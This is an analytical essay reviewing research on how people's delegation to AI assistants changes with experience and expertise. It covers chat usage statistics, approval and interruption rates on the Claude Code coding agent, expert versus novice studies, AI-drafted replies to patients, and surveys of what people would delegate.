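The spring 2026 report classifies what conversations produce, which brings us closer to knowing who receives the output. Anthropic found an identifiable output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. Explanations were the most common, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Work conversations produced more documents (20%) and email drafts (7%) but fewer explanations (9%, compared with a quarter of personal conversations).

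Anthropic doesn't compare these outputs by tenure. Because long-time users have more work conversations, they might produce slightly more documents and emails, and fewer explanations, than newer users. This would work against a shift to self-assistance.

The report's survey of about 9,700 Claude users includes tenure only as a control. People who used Claude in more automated ways were more optimistic about how AI would affect their work, and adjusting for tenure barely changed that result. The survey also compares people by years of work experience, which is closer to domain expertise than tenure is. Those with at least 15 years put the share of their tasks that AI could do alone about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that needs judgement and an understanding of context. These answers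 are evidence of how much people trust AI, not how much they rely on it.

### Asking and doing on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified messages as Asking, Doing or Expressing, the categories that Leiva and colleagues later applied to teachers. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages were Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing.

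These categories don't correspond to automation and augmentation. If someone asks for an email and then requests six changes, all seven messages probably count as Doing, while Anthropic might classify the conversation as task iteration. Directive use on Claude could therefore fall without any rise in Asking.

The setting also makes a large difference. At work, 56% of messages are "Doing" messages, which ask the assistant to complete a task, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The share was similar among teachers on SchoolAI, at just over half.

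Asking and Doing were about level in mid-2024, but by July 2025 Asking had risen to just over half of all messages. New users may have arrived with different habits, or existing users may have changed theirs. The clearest evidence comes from the split between work and non-work messages. Non-work messages rose from 53% of the total in 2024 to more than 70% in 2025. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work use happened within groups of people who had signed up at the same time, as they gradually shifted toward using ChatGPT for their private lives.

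The fall in the work share of messages from 47% to about 30% would increase Asking even if nobody handled their work differently. Doing makes up 56% of work messages and 40% of all messages, so with work at 30%, it must make up about a third of non-work messages. The fall in the work share would then reduce Doing by about four percentage points. Some of the growth in Asking therefore probably happened within sign-up groups, but this part reflects what people used ChatGPT for and doesn't show that they became more reluctant to hand over work.

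Claude's long-time users seem to show the opposite pattern. Personal use made up 38% of conversations among people who had signed up a year earlier, against 44% among the newest users. Both findings can be true because Anthropic compared different people at one moment, while the ChatGPT figures follow sign-up groups over time. Early adopters could start out using the assistant heavily for work, shift towards personal use, and still use it for work more than newcomers do.

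More recently, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing at work as outside it. This comparison between two settings doesn't show that individuals move from asking to doing as they gain experience, though OpenAI presents it as part of a shift in that direction.

### Following the same people

Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 individual users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. None had appeared in its logs in the previous three months, which suggests that most were new to it. They chose about 250 people for each number of active days, from one to 50 or more, so that occasional users would not greatly outnumber heavy ones. They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last. They also used a separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day to track changes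 in overall usage.

Across all conversations, the share of simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% to 49.2%, while more complex information gathering rose from 12.7% to 19.2% and text generation from 6.1% to 11.6%. One possible explanation is that people became more ambitious with practice.

Individual users barely changed, though. Their sentences became 6–10% longer, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 0–2%. The changes across all users were about three times as large, mainly because people who joined later behaved differently from the start.

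Individuals' conversations show little evidence that practice leads to more back-and-forth. Messages per conversation rose by about half across the population, but fell among people who were active on 11 to 25 days. The most active users, who were active on at least 26 days, used the assistant slightly more for text generation over time and did less open-ended exploring.

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their data. Habits were mostly stable there too, but this evidence is weaker. The researchers identified people by scrambled IP addresses, but several people can share an address, and one person's address can change. WildChat's users also made requests similar to those of Copilot's heaviest users, so they are a poor guide to occasional users.

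Copilot users also narrowed their use, pursuing 10–30% fewer kinds of task in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. Both findings can be true because OpenAI counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, a total that cannot fall. Someone who tries five kinds in the first month and only three in each later month, one of them new, will still have tried ten after six months.

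The Copilot data cover at most six months, and today's assistants can do far more than those of 2024, which may give people more reason to change their habits. Averages can also hide individual changes, since one person giving more orders can offset another giving fewer. Still, the Copilot data are a more direct test of learning than Anthropic's comparison of different people, and they make selection the likelier explanation for most of the gap in directive use. The people who went on to use Copilot most already wrote longer sentences and brought more complex tasks in their first conversations. Similarly, SchoolAI's power users preferred teacher tools from the start.

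## Programmers using Claude Code: more freedom for the agent, more interruptions

Unlike chat logs, a coding agent's logs show how much the agent may do before someone has to agree, as well as what people ask it to do. A programmer might type that the invoices page ignores time zones, and the agent then searches the project's files, reads the relevant ones, edits the code, runs the tests and reports back. Everything from the request to the report is one turn. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, and Anthropic counted around ten actions per turn on average, sometimes more than 100. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

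According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when Anthropic collected the data discussed here, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each command or file change before going ahead. Users can instead auto-approve every action. In either mode, they can interrupt the agent in the middle of a turn to redirect it. A programmer who approves by hand sees a command to delete a folder before it runs, while one who auto-approves has to notice it as it scrolls past.

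### Approvals and interruptions by experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Full auto-approval rose gradually, from roughly 20% of sessions to more than 40% by the time users had completed 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

The experienced users in this study had used Claude Code heavily, but not for long. Anthropic published the results on 18 February, so nobody in the sample had used it for more than five months. Reaching 750 sessions in that time takes about five sessions every day. Most people who try a coding agent never use it that much, and those who do probably differed from the others at the start, for instance because they write software all day.

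They also had better models by the time they became experienced. Most people probably reached their 750th session late in the five months, after Claude Opus 4.5 was released in November. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* reports that better models led developers at 500 companies using Cursor, a rival coding tool, to use AI more between July 2025 and March 2026. Some of the rise in auto-approval could therefore be a response to a more reliable agent, and a newcomer in February would have responded the same way.

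Anthropic offers some evidence that better models do not fully explain why users give the agent more freedom. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, and they grew smoothly rather than jumping with each model release. But that measures how long the agent runs, and does little to explain why a typical user stops approving actions by hand. A simpler reason is that new users started with manual approval and had to change a setting to turn it off. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the shift may be people setting up the product the way they like it.

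Outside research provides some support for a link between experience and autonomy. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers, in which people with more AI experience accepted more autonomy, as did people with more tolerance for risk. In the paper's own survey, 203 developers who use coding agents reported how much autonomy they gave the agent in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities only 2.1%. If autonomy depends that much on the person, it matters a great deal who becomes a heavy user.

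### Does more interrupting mean closer monitoring?

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. It takes the higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder, however, reported that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubles, but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run to the end.

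Switching to auto-approval could by itself produce the rise in interruptions, even if programmers paid no more attention than before. Anthropic points out that a programmer who approves commands by hand can reject a bad one and has little need to interrupt. Once she turns on auto-approval, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent mid-turn.

Suppose all sessions have the same number of turns, and that users at every level of experience interrupt 1% of turns in manual sessions and 21% in auto-approved ones.

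| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---:|---:|
| Manual sessions | 80% | 60% |
| Auto-approved sessions | 20% | 40% |
| Interruptions in manual sessions, per 100 turns overall | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Interruptions in auto-approved sessions, per 100 turns overall | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| All interruptions, per 100 turns | 5.0 | 9.0 |

These are the only constant rates that reproduce both of Anthropic's figures exactly, and they do so though nobody in the example behaves differently within either mode. Interruptions rose by 80% while auto-approved sessions doubled, so with constant rates, nearly all interruptions would have to come from auto-approved sessions.

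A ratio of 21 to 1 seems high. If users interrupted 4% of turns in manual sessions and 9% in auto-approved ones, newer users would still interrupt 5% of turns overall, but experienced users would interrupt only 6%, leaving three of the four extra points unexplained. The effect also depends on how many turns each kind of session has. If auto-approved sessions had twice as many as manual ones, the change of mode could raise the rate from 5% to 8.6% at most. The change of mode therefore probably explains some of the rise, but explaining all of it would require rather extreme assumptions.

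Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing interruption rates by mode and experience together. The best comparison would be between the same users' early and late auto-approved sessions. If the interruption rate stayed flat, the overall rise would come from the change of mode, but if it went up, the users or their tasks must have changed. The tasks compared would need to be similarly difficult, because people interrupt more on complex tasks, and Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder ones.

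Counting interruptions per action would also help. Suppose newer users' turns contain 10 actions and experienced users' turns contain 20. Newer users, who interrupt 5% of turns, would then interrupt 5 times per thousand actions. Experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, would interrupt 4.5 times, which is slightly less often per action.

Even a real increase in interruptions wouldn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by apparent cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had enough help already or wanted to take the next step personally. A programmer who stops the agent to run the tests herself is supervising it in some sense, but she hasn't caught an error. A good measure of monitoring would also have to include the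 errors that users let through, which don't appear in the log as interruptions.

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models improved over those months, and interventions per session are a different measure from interruptions per turn. Still, the staff were gaining experience too, so more practice doesn't always lead to more intervention.

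### Supervision before and after the turn

Interrupting is only one way to supervise a coding agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) identified four ways from interviews with developers: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing the work afterwards. A programmer who spends ten minutes planning with the agent and then reads every changed line at the end may never interrupt it, so she would look inattentive in the February figures.

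Reviewing the agent's work afterwards seems to be much more common than interrupting it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to log their work with coding agents in public projects. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to the rate for Anthropic's newer users. They pushed back afterwards about ten times as often, following about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken.

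The rise in Anthropic's data could thus partly reflect a change in when users correct the agent. If a user who pushes back after 46 turns in 100 starts making four of those corrections while the agent is still working, her interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, though she corrects the agent no more often than before. Correcting it earlier would be sensible, since it keeps the agent from building on a mistake, but it would not mean she was supervising the agent more closely.

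Baumann and colleagues also found that users often interrupt just as the agent finishes planning and is about to start work. The tool call that ends planning makes up 0.1% of all the agents' tool calls but is the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Stopping the agent there is closer to declining to approve a plan than to noticing a mistake partway through the work.

Interruption rates in this dataset were stable over the months, and users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when it wrote none. But how often users correct the agent is a poor guide to how well they check its work. Code that developers saved to their projects had 0.47 newly introduced security weaknesses per thousand lines when the agent wrote more than 99% of it, compared with 0.12 when people wrote it all. The projects may have differed in other ways, but users who complain about half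 the agent's answers can evidently still miss security weaknesses.

These developers are not typical, because they chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. The data also leaves out sessions whose output the user threw away entirely, which may well have contained many interruptions. Baumann and colleagues tracked the rates by calendar month rather than by each user's experience, so the stable rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding.

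Wu and colleagues' survey tests more directly whether people who give the agent more freedom take other precautions to compensate. The respondents had used coding agents for a median of 12 months, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which supports Anthropic's account. But in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and type of action tested, developers who gave the agent more autonomy also tended to approve its actions without close review more often. More autonomy was not associated with more safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can access, in any of 110 combinations.

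Developers who checked the agent's code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving its actions. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. An action can do damage that never appears in the code, for example if the agent reads a file of passwords. More people also said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (about 65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

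So many users probably do monitor the agent actively, but they seem to check mainly whether it is building the right thing. The answers are self-reported, and the comparison is between developers with different habits, not between beginners and experienced users.

### Domain expertise and the work done per instruction

The February study measures experience with the tool, while Anthropic's June 2026 study examines how users' knowledge of the subject matters. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That averages fewer than two sessions per person, so the results compare different people rather than tracking individuals as they learn.

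Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions are about what to do, which approach to take and when the work is finished. Execution decisions are about how to do it, such as which files to change and what code to write. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, so they mostly decided what to do and left Claude to decide how. This count gives a choice that shapes the whole project the same weight as one that affects a single file.

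Claude tended to take more actions between prompts when it made more of the decisions. When users made over 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per turn. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16.

Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in sessions the model rated as novice, and about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert ones. Much of that gap seems to come from differences in the work itself. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found 9% more actions and 13% more output for each step up the five-point expertise scale. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output, compared with 140% and more than 400% before adjustment.

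Experts could hand over more labour per instruction but fewer important decisions, so a longer chain of actions doesn't necessarily mean that they have given up more control. Suppose an accountant asks Claude for a script to reconcile two ledgers and specifies six rules the script must enforce. Claude may need a dozen actions to carry out that prompt, but the accountant has already made the decisions that matter. Someone who only asks Claude to make the ledgers match might set off five actions, while leaving Claude to decide what counts as a match.

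Sessions with more expert users also succeeded more often. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success if a model judges that the user achieved their goal and the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code (changes saved to the project's history). With the type and value of the work held constant, novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, and sessions rated intermediate or higher met it 28–33% of the time. When partial success also counts, the figures are 77% and 91–92%. Most of the benefit comes from knowing the subject reasonably well, and mastery adds only a little.

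Experts also recover from trouble more often than novices. Among sessions with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, 15% of expert sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novice sessions. Novices gave up without any code written in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

These results are partly circular because Anthropic rates expertise and success from the same transcript. The expertise rating depends partly on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user. Suppose two equally knowledgeable programmers type the same request. In the first session, Claude finds the bug and the tests pass. In the second, Claude misreads the project, the programmer accepts its wrong diagnosis, and Claude later has to correct both itself and the programmer. The second programmer looks less expert only because the session went badly.

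Asking for verification links the measures of expertise and success even more directly. A user who tells Claude to run the tests shows a sign of expertise and also makes the transcript more likely to contain passing tests, which count as evidence of success. A user who gets equally good code but checks it later in her browser could score lower on both. Knowing the subject probably makes some difference, but these two problems could inflate the gap between 15% and 28–33%, and controlling for the type of task does not remove them.

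Anthropic's comparison by occupation has less of this problem, because the model infers occupation from clues such as file names, vocabulary and project documents. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. That is good evidence that a programming background is no longer essential, but it is a weak test of domain expertise, because people outside software can still be experts in the task. A better test would rate expertise before the session and judge success by whether the code is still in use a month later.

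### Who decides, and who only approves

In a small study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) measured expertise separately from the session. They asked 20 professionals at a large technology company about their data-science skills, then watched them work with an AI agent on the same task for 30 minutes. Eight counted as experts in data science. The other 12, who were designers, product managers and software engineers, counted as novices in that field only.

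The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data that doesn't record who left. Without guidance, an agent tends to invent the missing information. It might label everyone with many late-night emails and few meetings as likely to leave, and then "predict" that label from their emails and meetings. The resulting accuracy of over 90% is meaningless because the model only recovers the rule the agent made up, a problem data scientists call label leakage.

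Ma and colleagues sum up the difference in working styles as "experts decide, novices approve". Five of the eight experts steered the method while the agent worked, compared with one of the 12 novices. Ten novices and three experts left the implementation to the agent. One senior designer used only two prompts. In the first he pasted in the whole brief and let the agent make the plan, and in the second he asked it whether the result met the requirements. He finished with a complete notebook (a document that combines code, results and explanation) but scored zero on questions about how it worked.

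Experts understood their own work better on average, scoring 51% against novices' 22%, though three experts scored zero. One of the three had handed the job to three subagents and ran out of time before he could review their work. The experts' notebooks were less complete than the novices' and only slightly more valid, at 59% of the available marks compared with 50%. Expertise changed how people worked much more than it protected them from label leakage, the mistake the task was designed to provoke. Four of the six experts who trained a model had leakage in it, as did seven of the nine novices, and none of these 11 people noticed.

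Ma and colleagues also compared how much people said they delegated with how much they actually delegated, on a scale from 1 (the agent works autonomously) to 5 (the human is fully involved). People who delegated more tended to finish more of the task but understand less of it. Observed scores, which are higher when people delegate less, had a correlation of −0.59 with how complete the notebook was and +0.73 with how well the person understood it. The 30-minute limit probably strengthened this trade-off, since job applicants given the original version of the task had several days.

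Before the session, novices described themselves as more involved than they turned out to be, by 1.08 points on average. Seven of the 12 overstated their involvement, and the other five matched their observed scores. Experts understated theirs by only 0.12 points on average, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign that they were calibrated or modest. But none of the eight experts matched their observed score. Three overstated their involvement and five understated it, so their errors mostly cancelled out in the average.

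The novices may also have described themselves accurately. The question was about their usual work, and a designer who says she leads the AI when she designs may be right. If so, the gap shows that people give up more control outside their own field, rather than that novices misjudge their habits. Either way, an answer about delegation in general is a poor guide to what someone will do with an unfamiliar task, which is also a reason to be cautious about the autonomy ratings in Wu and colleagues' survey.

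Familiarity with the problem may explain why these experts held on to the decisions and finished less, while the experts in Anthropic's data got more than twice as many actions from each prompt. One expert data scientist said that in his daily work he reads only the agent's summaries, but that he starts more manually when a dataset is new to him. Another began with a simple model he could follow and said that after this "you can give the agent more freedom". Experts may therefore supervise closely until they understand the problem and delegate heavily afterwards. A 30-minute session with new data would mostly capture the first stage, while Claude Code's logs include many people working on projects they know well.

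### Experienced developers on Cursor

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied developers using Cursor in 2025, which provides a check from outside Anthropic. He measured experience in years of work, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment of the user's expertise. According to RDEL's newsletter summary of the study, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate. The difference remained after he controlled for role, sector and seniority.

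Sarkar's result agrees with Anthropic's June finding that people who know their subject hand over more work, though the effect is small. It seems to be specific to agents. Less experienced developers accepted more suggestions from autocomplete, which proposes the next few lines as a programmer types. This is possibly because developers only have to accept or reject autocomplete's suggestions, whereas an agent needs instructions, and experienced developers can write better ones. LeadDev reports that experienced developers were also more likely to start by asking the agent to explain something or draw up a plan, much as Ma and colleagues' experts explored the data before building anything.

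But a higher acceptance rate is as ambiguous as a higher auto-approval rate. Experienced developers may get better code because they ask for it more precisely, or they may check it less. Sarkar found that after the agent became Cursor's default way of generating code, 24 organisations with access merged 39% more changes per week into their shared code, relative to eight organisations without it. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not shift significantly over the next six months. That is reassuring about the organisations as a whole, but to choose between the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how often experienced and less experienced developers later had to reverse the code they accepted.

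## Messages to patients, colleagues and customers

Evidence from hospitals, event organisers and firms gives little support for the idea that people generally pull back from using AI for messages as they gain experience. The SchoolAI teachers' declining time on student chatbots might suggest that experience makes people wary of letting AI communicate with others. If so, that wariness should be clearest in messages, because nobody can unsend an email that a patient or customer has already read, whereas a programmer can usually undo a coding agent's work before anyone else sees it.

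### Draft replies to patients

Doctors receive many written questions from patients through online portals, and some hospitals now use AI to draft the replies. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) studies such a system at a large Dutch university hospital. One language model sorts each incoming message into a category, such as test results or medication, and another drafts a reply using the message and parts of the patient's record. The doctor sees the message and the draft, then starts from either the draft or a blank reply. The system is designed for doctors to review the drafts, and the software doesn't let them send a draft straight to the patient.

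In one example from the study, a patient who had caught norovirus needed to send in a stool sample. The draft said the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and suggested waiting until then. The doctor told the patient to wait four weeks, explained what further tests might follow a high result, and added some sympathy.

Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies, 58% of which they started from the AI draft. Only 43% of those draft-based replies, or about a quarter of all replies, met the researchers' threshold of a 10% word match with the draft. This probably understates the drafts' influence, because on a second measure of shared wording, the draft-based replies below the threshold still had a median overlap of 58% with the draft, compared with 16% for replies that began blank.

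| Median per reply | Began blank | Began from draft, under 10% match | Began from draft, 10% match or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of all replies | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Reading before starting | 34 s | 54 s | 53 s |
| Writing | 88 s | 100 s | 74 s |
| Total time | 157 s | 171 s | 153 s |
| Length of reply | 34 words | 37 words | 54 words |

Clinicians who kept much of the draft wrote faster but spent longer reading first, and their total time did not differ significantly from that of clinicians who began with a blank reply. American studies found similar results. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians, found longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* also found no time savings over five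 weeks, but clinicians reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion, perhaps because editing is less tiring than writing.

Clinicians in the American studies used a smaller share of drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists three live hospital trials with rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20%. The Dutch figure of 58% counts every reply that began from a draft, even if the doctor deleted nearly all of it, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Dutch doctors were more enthusiastic.

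Clinicians also rarely send a draft unedited. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in hospital pilots nearly always needed to edit drafts before sending them. In the trial where clinicians used 17.5% of drafts, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. If the 2.6% is a share of all drafts, that is about one in seven of the drafts they used.

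Clinicians have good reason to be careful with AI drafts. Hu and colleagues' review covers a simulated cancer clinic in which about 7% of drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. Patients can't easily protect themselves by being more sceptical of AI messages, because they often don't recognise them. In another study in the review, patients could not tell whether a person or an AI had written 76% of the messages.

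### Do clinicians choose the right drafts?

Reviewing a draft protects the patient only if the clinician can tell a good draft from a bad one. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in 1,570 drafts. The 132 drafts that clinicians had used averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 for the 1,438 they had discarded. The discarded drafts were more likely to leave a question partly unanswered, include another patient's data or greet the patient by the wrong name.

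This is a sign of calibrated reliance, although simple questions may produce drafts that both have fewer errors and are easier to use. Clinicians also discarded many drafts in which the checker found no errors. It found 989 errors across all the discarded drafts, so at least 449 of those drafts had none, which is more than three times the number of drafts that clinicians used.

Discarding a correct draft can be sensible, though it may look like disuse. If a patient asks whether to keep taking a tablet, a doctor who knows the answer can type "yes, until I see you on Thursday" faster than she can read and trim a paragraph. A medically correct draft can also be unsuitable for the clinic.

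In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine ophthalmologists to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery from scratch, by editing an AI draft directly, or by telling the AI what to change. Much of their editing adapted generic answers to local practice and to what their patients would expect. Such edits draw on domain expertise beyond medical knowledge, since a visiting surgeon might know just as much about cataracts but not which day the clinic sees patients after surgery.

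Telling the AI what to change took less effort than editing directly, but it introduced errors. A doctor who does this delegates part of the correction as well as the first draft, and then has a second version to check. Some of the ophthalmologists' answers also showed automation bias, a tendency to accept what the machine produced. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which poor drafts either add to clinicians' work because they need heavy editing or reach the patient unedited.

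### Experience with the drafting tools

These studies provide much more evidence on how often clinicians use drafts than on how their use changes with practice. The best hint of a change comes from the trial with the 17.5% rate, where use rose to 35.8% at a later follow-up. However, the first phases included only 27 physicians, and 17 nurses had joined by the follow-up.

The nurses could account for the whole rise. If they received drafts in proportion to their numbers, and the physicians still used 17.5% of theirs, the nurses would have had to use about 65% of their own, which is high but not impossible. Nurses may answer more routine questions, and in another trial in the review they were more likely than physicians to recommend the tool. The rise could also have come partly from physicians learning and partly from nurses using more of their drafts than physicians did.

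The Dutch clinicians had little opportunity to learn, since they sent only about nine replies each on average, or roughly one every two weeks. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues expect a learning curve. With far more practice, a doctor might learn to tell from the first line whether a draft is worth keeping, which would shorten the extra reading.

How often clinicians use AI drafts seems to depend heavily on their specialty. Otolaryngologists began 93% of their replies from a draft, while oncologists did so for only 21%. All specialties shared the same prompts (the standing instructions to the model), which may have suited some kinds of question better than others. A hospital's overall rate of draft use therefore depends partly on which departments have the tool.

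Hu and colleagues' review lists no comparisons by seniority among the main findings of the live trials, so it is unclear whether a consultant with 25 years of practice uses drafts more or less than a doctor in her second year. The consultant can spot a mistake faster, but she can also write the reply faster. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), about a newer drafting model, still lists the time doctors spend editing as a question for future work.

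For *When AI Writes Back*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 physicians at an American academic health centre who had been in a pilot of AI-drafted replies for at least three months. Most had no ethical objection to AI drafts as long as they reviewed each message and had the final say. One compared this to signing off on a reply by a nurse or a trainee. Three explicitly opposed fully automated replies.

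Some of their choices depended on the recipient. A psychiatrist avoided AI drafts for patients who were paranoid about technology, or removed the notice that AI had helped with the message. Another physician worried less about doctors than about overworked medical assistants, who might click through drafts without reading them.

These doctors wanted to remain between the AI and the patient, but there is no evidence that they learned this from experience. They were volunteers, and Hu and colleagues interviewed each of them only once, so they may well have held the same view before their first AI draft. Sixteen of the 21 had also been in the pilot for six months or less.

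### An agent that writes to colleagues

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave people more freedom to choose how much to hand over. Its agent helps organisers invite speakers to a seminar series. It tracks who has replied, proposes the next step and drafts the emails. When the organiser edits a draft or makes a decision, the agent turns this into a template or rule for next time. If a speaker requests something that no rule covers, such as presenting over Zoom, the agent stops and asks the organiser what to do.

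In the laboratory study, ten people from a university community used the system for an hour on each of two consecutive days. All were aged 21 to 30 and used generative AI daily, though half had little or no experience of coordinating other people. Each had to schedule four speakers, played by AI models, for four dates. The table shows participants' ratings out of 7. The comfort ratings start before the first session, and the reliance rating starts after it.

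| Rating | First | After second session |
|---|---:|---:|
| Comfort with AI planning | about 5 | about 6.5 |
| Comfort with AI drafting emails | about 5.7 | nearly 6.8 |
| Comfort with AI drafting and sending emails | about 3 | about 4.3 |
| Reported reliance on the system | 4.90 | 5.75 |

Participants became more comfortable both with having the agent draft messages for their review and with letting it send messages directly to recipients, which suggests that users don't simply stop delegating messages to others as they gain experience. But they remained more comfortable with drafting. After two days, they rated letting the agent send emails only slightly above the middle of the scale, well below their initial rating for drafting.

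Participants became much more comfortable with automatic sending for first invitations, which follow a formula, but not significantly more comfortable with it for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. One participant explained that such emails usually fall outside the plan. To write one, the agent has to notice that something is unclear, work out what is missing and ask for it tactfully. Participants wanted to handle these emails and decide on unusual requests themselves.

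The ratings may have risen because the agent improved, so they don't show that people came to trust the same agent more. By the second day it had incorporated their edits, and one participant reported having fewer corrections to make because the agent had picked up their style. Becoming more comfortable with an agent that has improved is good calibration. Separating the effect of the agent's improvement from that of growing trust would require a comparison group whose agent kept none of their edits.

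Participants also seemed ready to check less. One said they now skimmed other parts of the system because they knew it would flag problems. In a separate test with 100 scenarios, the flagging feature was right about whether to ask the user 93% of the time. Its errors could include needless questions, which do little harm, and missed problems, which a user who skims is less likely to catch. The speakers in the laboratory were simulated and couldn't take offence, so a missed problem there would have had no consequences for the participant.

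Long and colleagues then ran three live trials, each lasting 4 to 12 days, in which two PhD student organisers invited 27 speakers in total. Both had spent at least two hours rehearsing with simulated versions of the real candidates. The organisers kept the right to approve every action, although this seems to have been part of the set-up rather than a choice they made after trying full automation. One organiser stressed that speakers should feel special, and adjusted the tone and frequency of the follow-ups. The same organiser returned to simulation for more practice because the real correspondence was more complicated than the rehearsals.

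### What people say they would delegate

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a much larger group, 289 American adults with some AI experience, between April and July 2026. Participants had not necessarily used the agents they were asked about. Each person rated one randomly chosen scenario from each of nine areas of life, with five scenarios per area, which gave 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of a task people would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

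Communication had the second-highest average at 2.37, just behind travel at 2.40 and well ahead of mental health and emotional support at 1.51. People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 25.3% of communication ratings, the highest share of any category, compared with 21.1% for travel and 11.1% for professional work.

This can be compatible with the doctors and the seminar organisers wanting to approve what went out. "Communication" is a broad category, and people can want an AI to do a whole task and still want to approve its messages. In their written answers about all kinds of tasks, many people wanted the AI to do the work but also wanted to approve it. One person wanted the AI to do nearly all the work of scheduling appointments, including finding and coordinating times, but ask for approval before confirming.

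The question also assumes that the AI can do the task completely, which removes much of the reason for checking. A doctor deciding whether to use a draft has no such guarantee. The answers are also stated preferences about hypothetical cases, and people who say they would delegate an email might hesitate before sending a real AI-written one to their manager.

In the survey, people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, by 0.16 points on the five-step scale after adjustment for trust, demographics and other factors. How often they used language models in general and how much they said they knew about AI made no significant difference. Willingness to delegate a task therefore seems to be linked to experience of using AI for that task, though experience may not be the cause, since people who like the idea of automating their emails are also more likely to have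 tried it.

In this survey, respondents' ratings of how much a task affected the well-being of people they cared about did not predict how much they wanted to automate it, once the other factors were taken into account. Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor. The well-being question covered only people the respondent cared about, so the result can't be extended to strangers, such as the recipients of sales emails.

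### When an organisation makes the choice

Many messages that AI writes for companies never pass through a chat window. A developer connects a model to the company's customer records and email system, and the software runs whenever there is work to do. Such software uses the model through an API, and Anthropic found that sales and outreach automation at least doubled its share of Anthropic's API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026.

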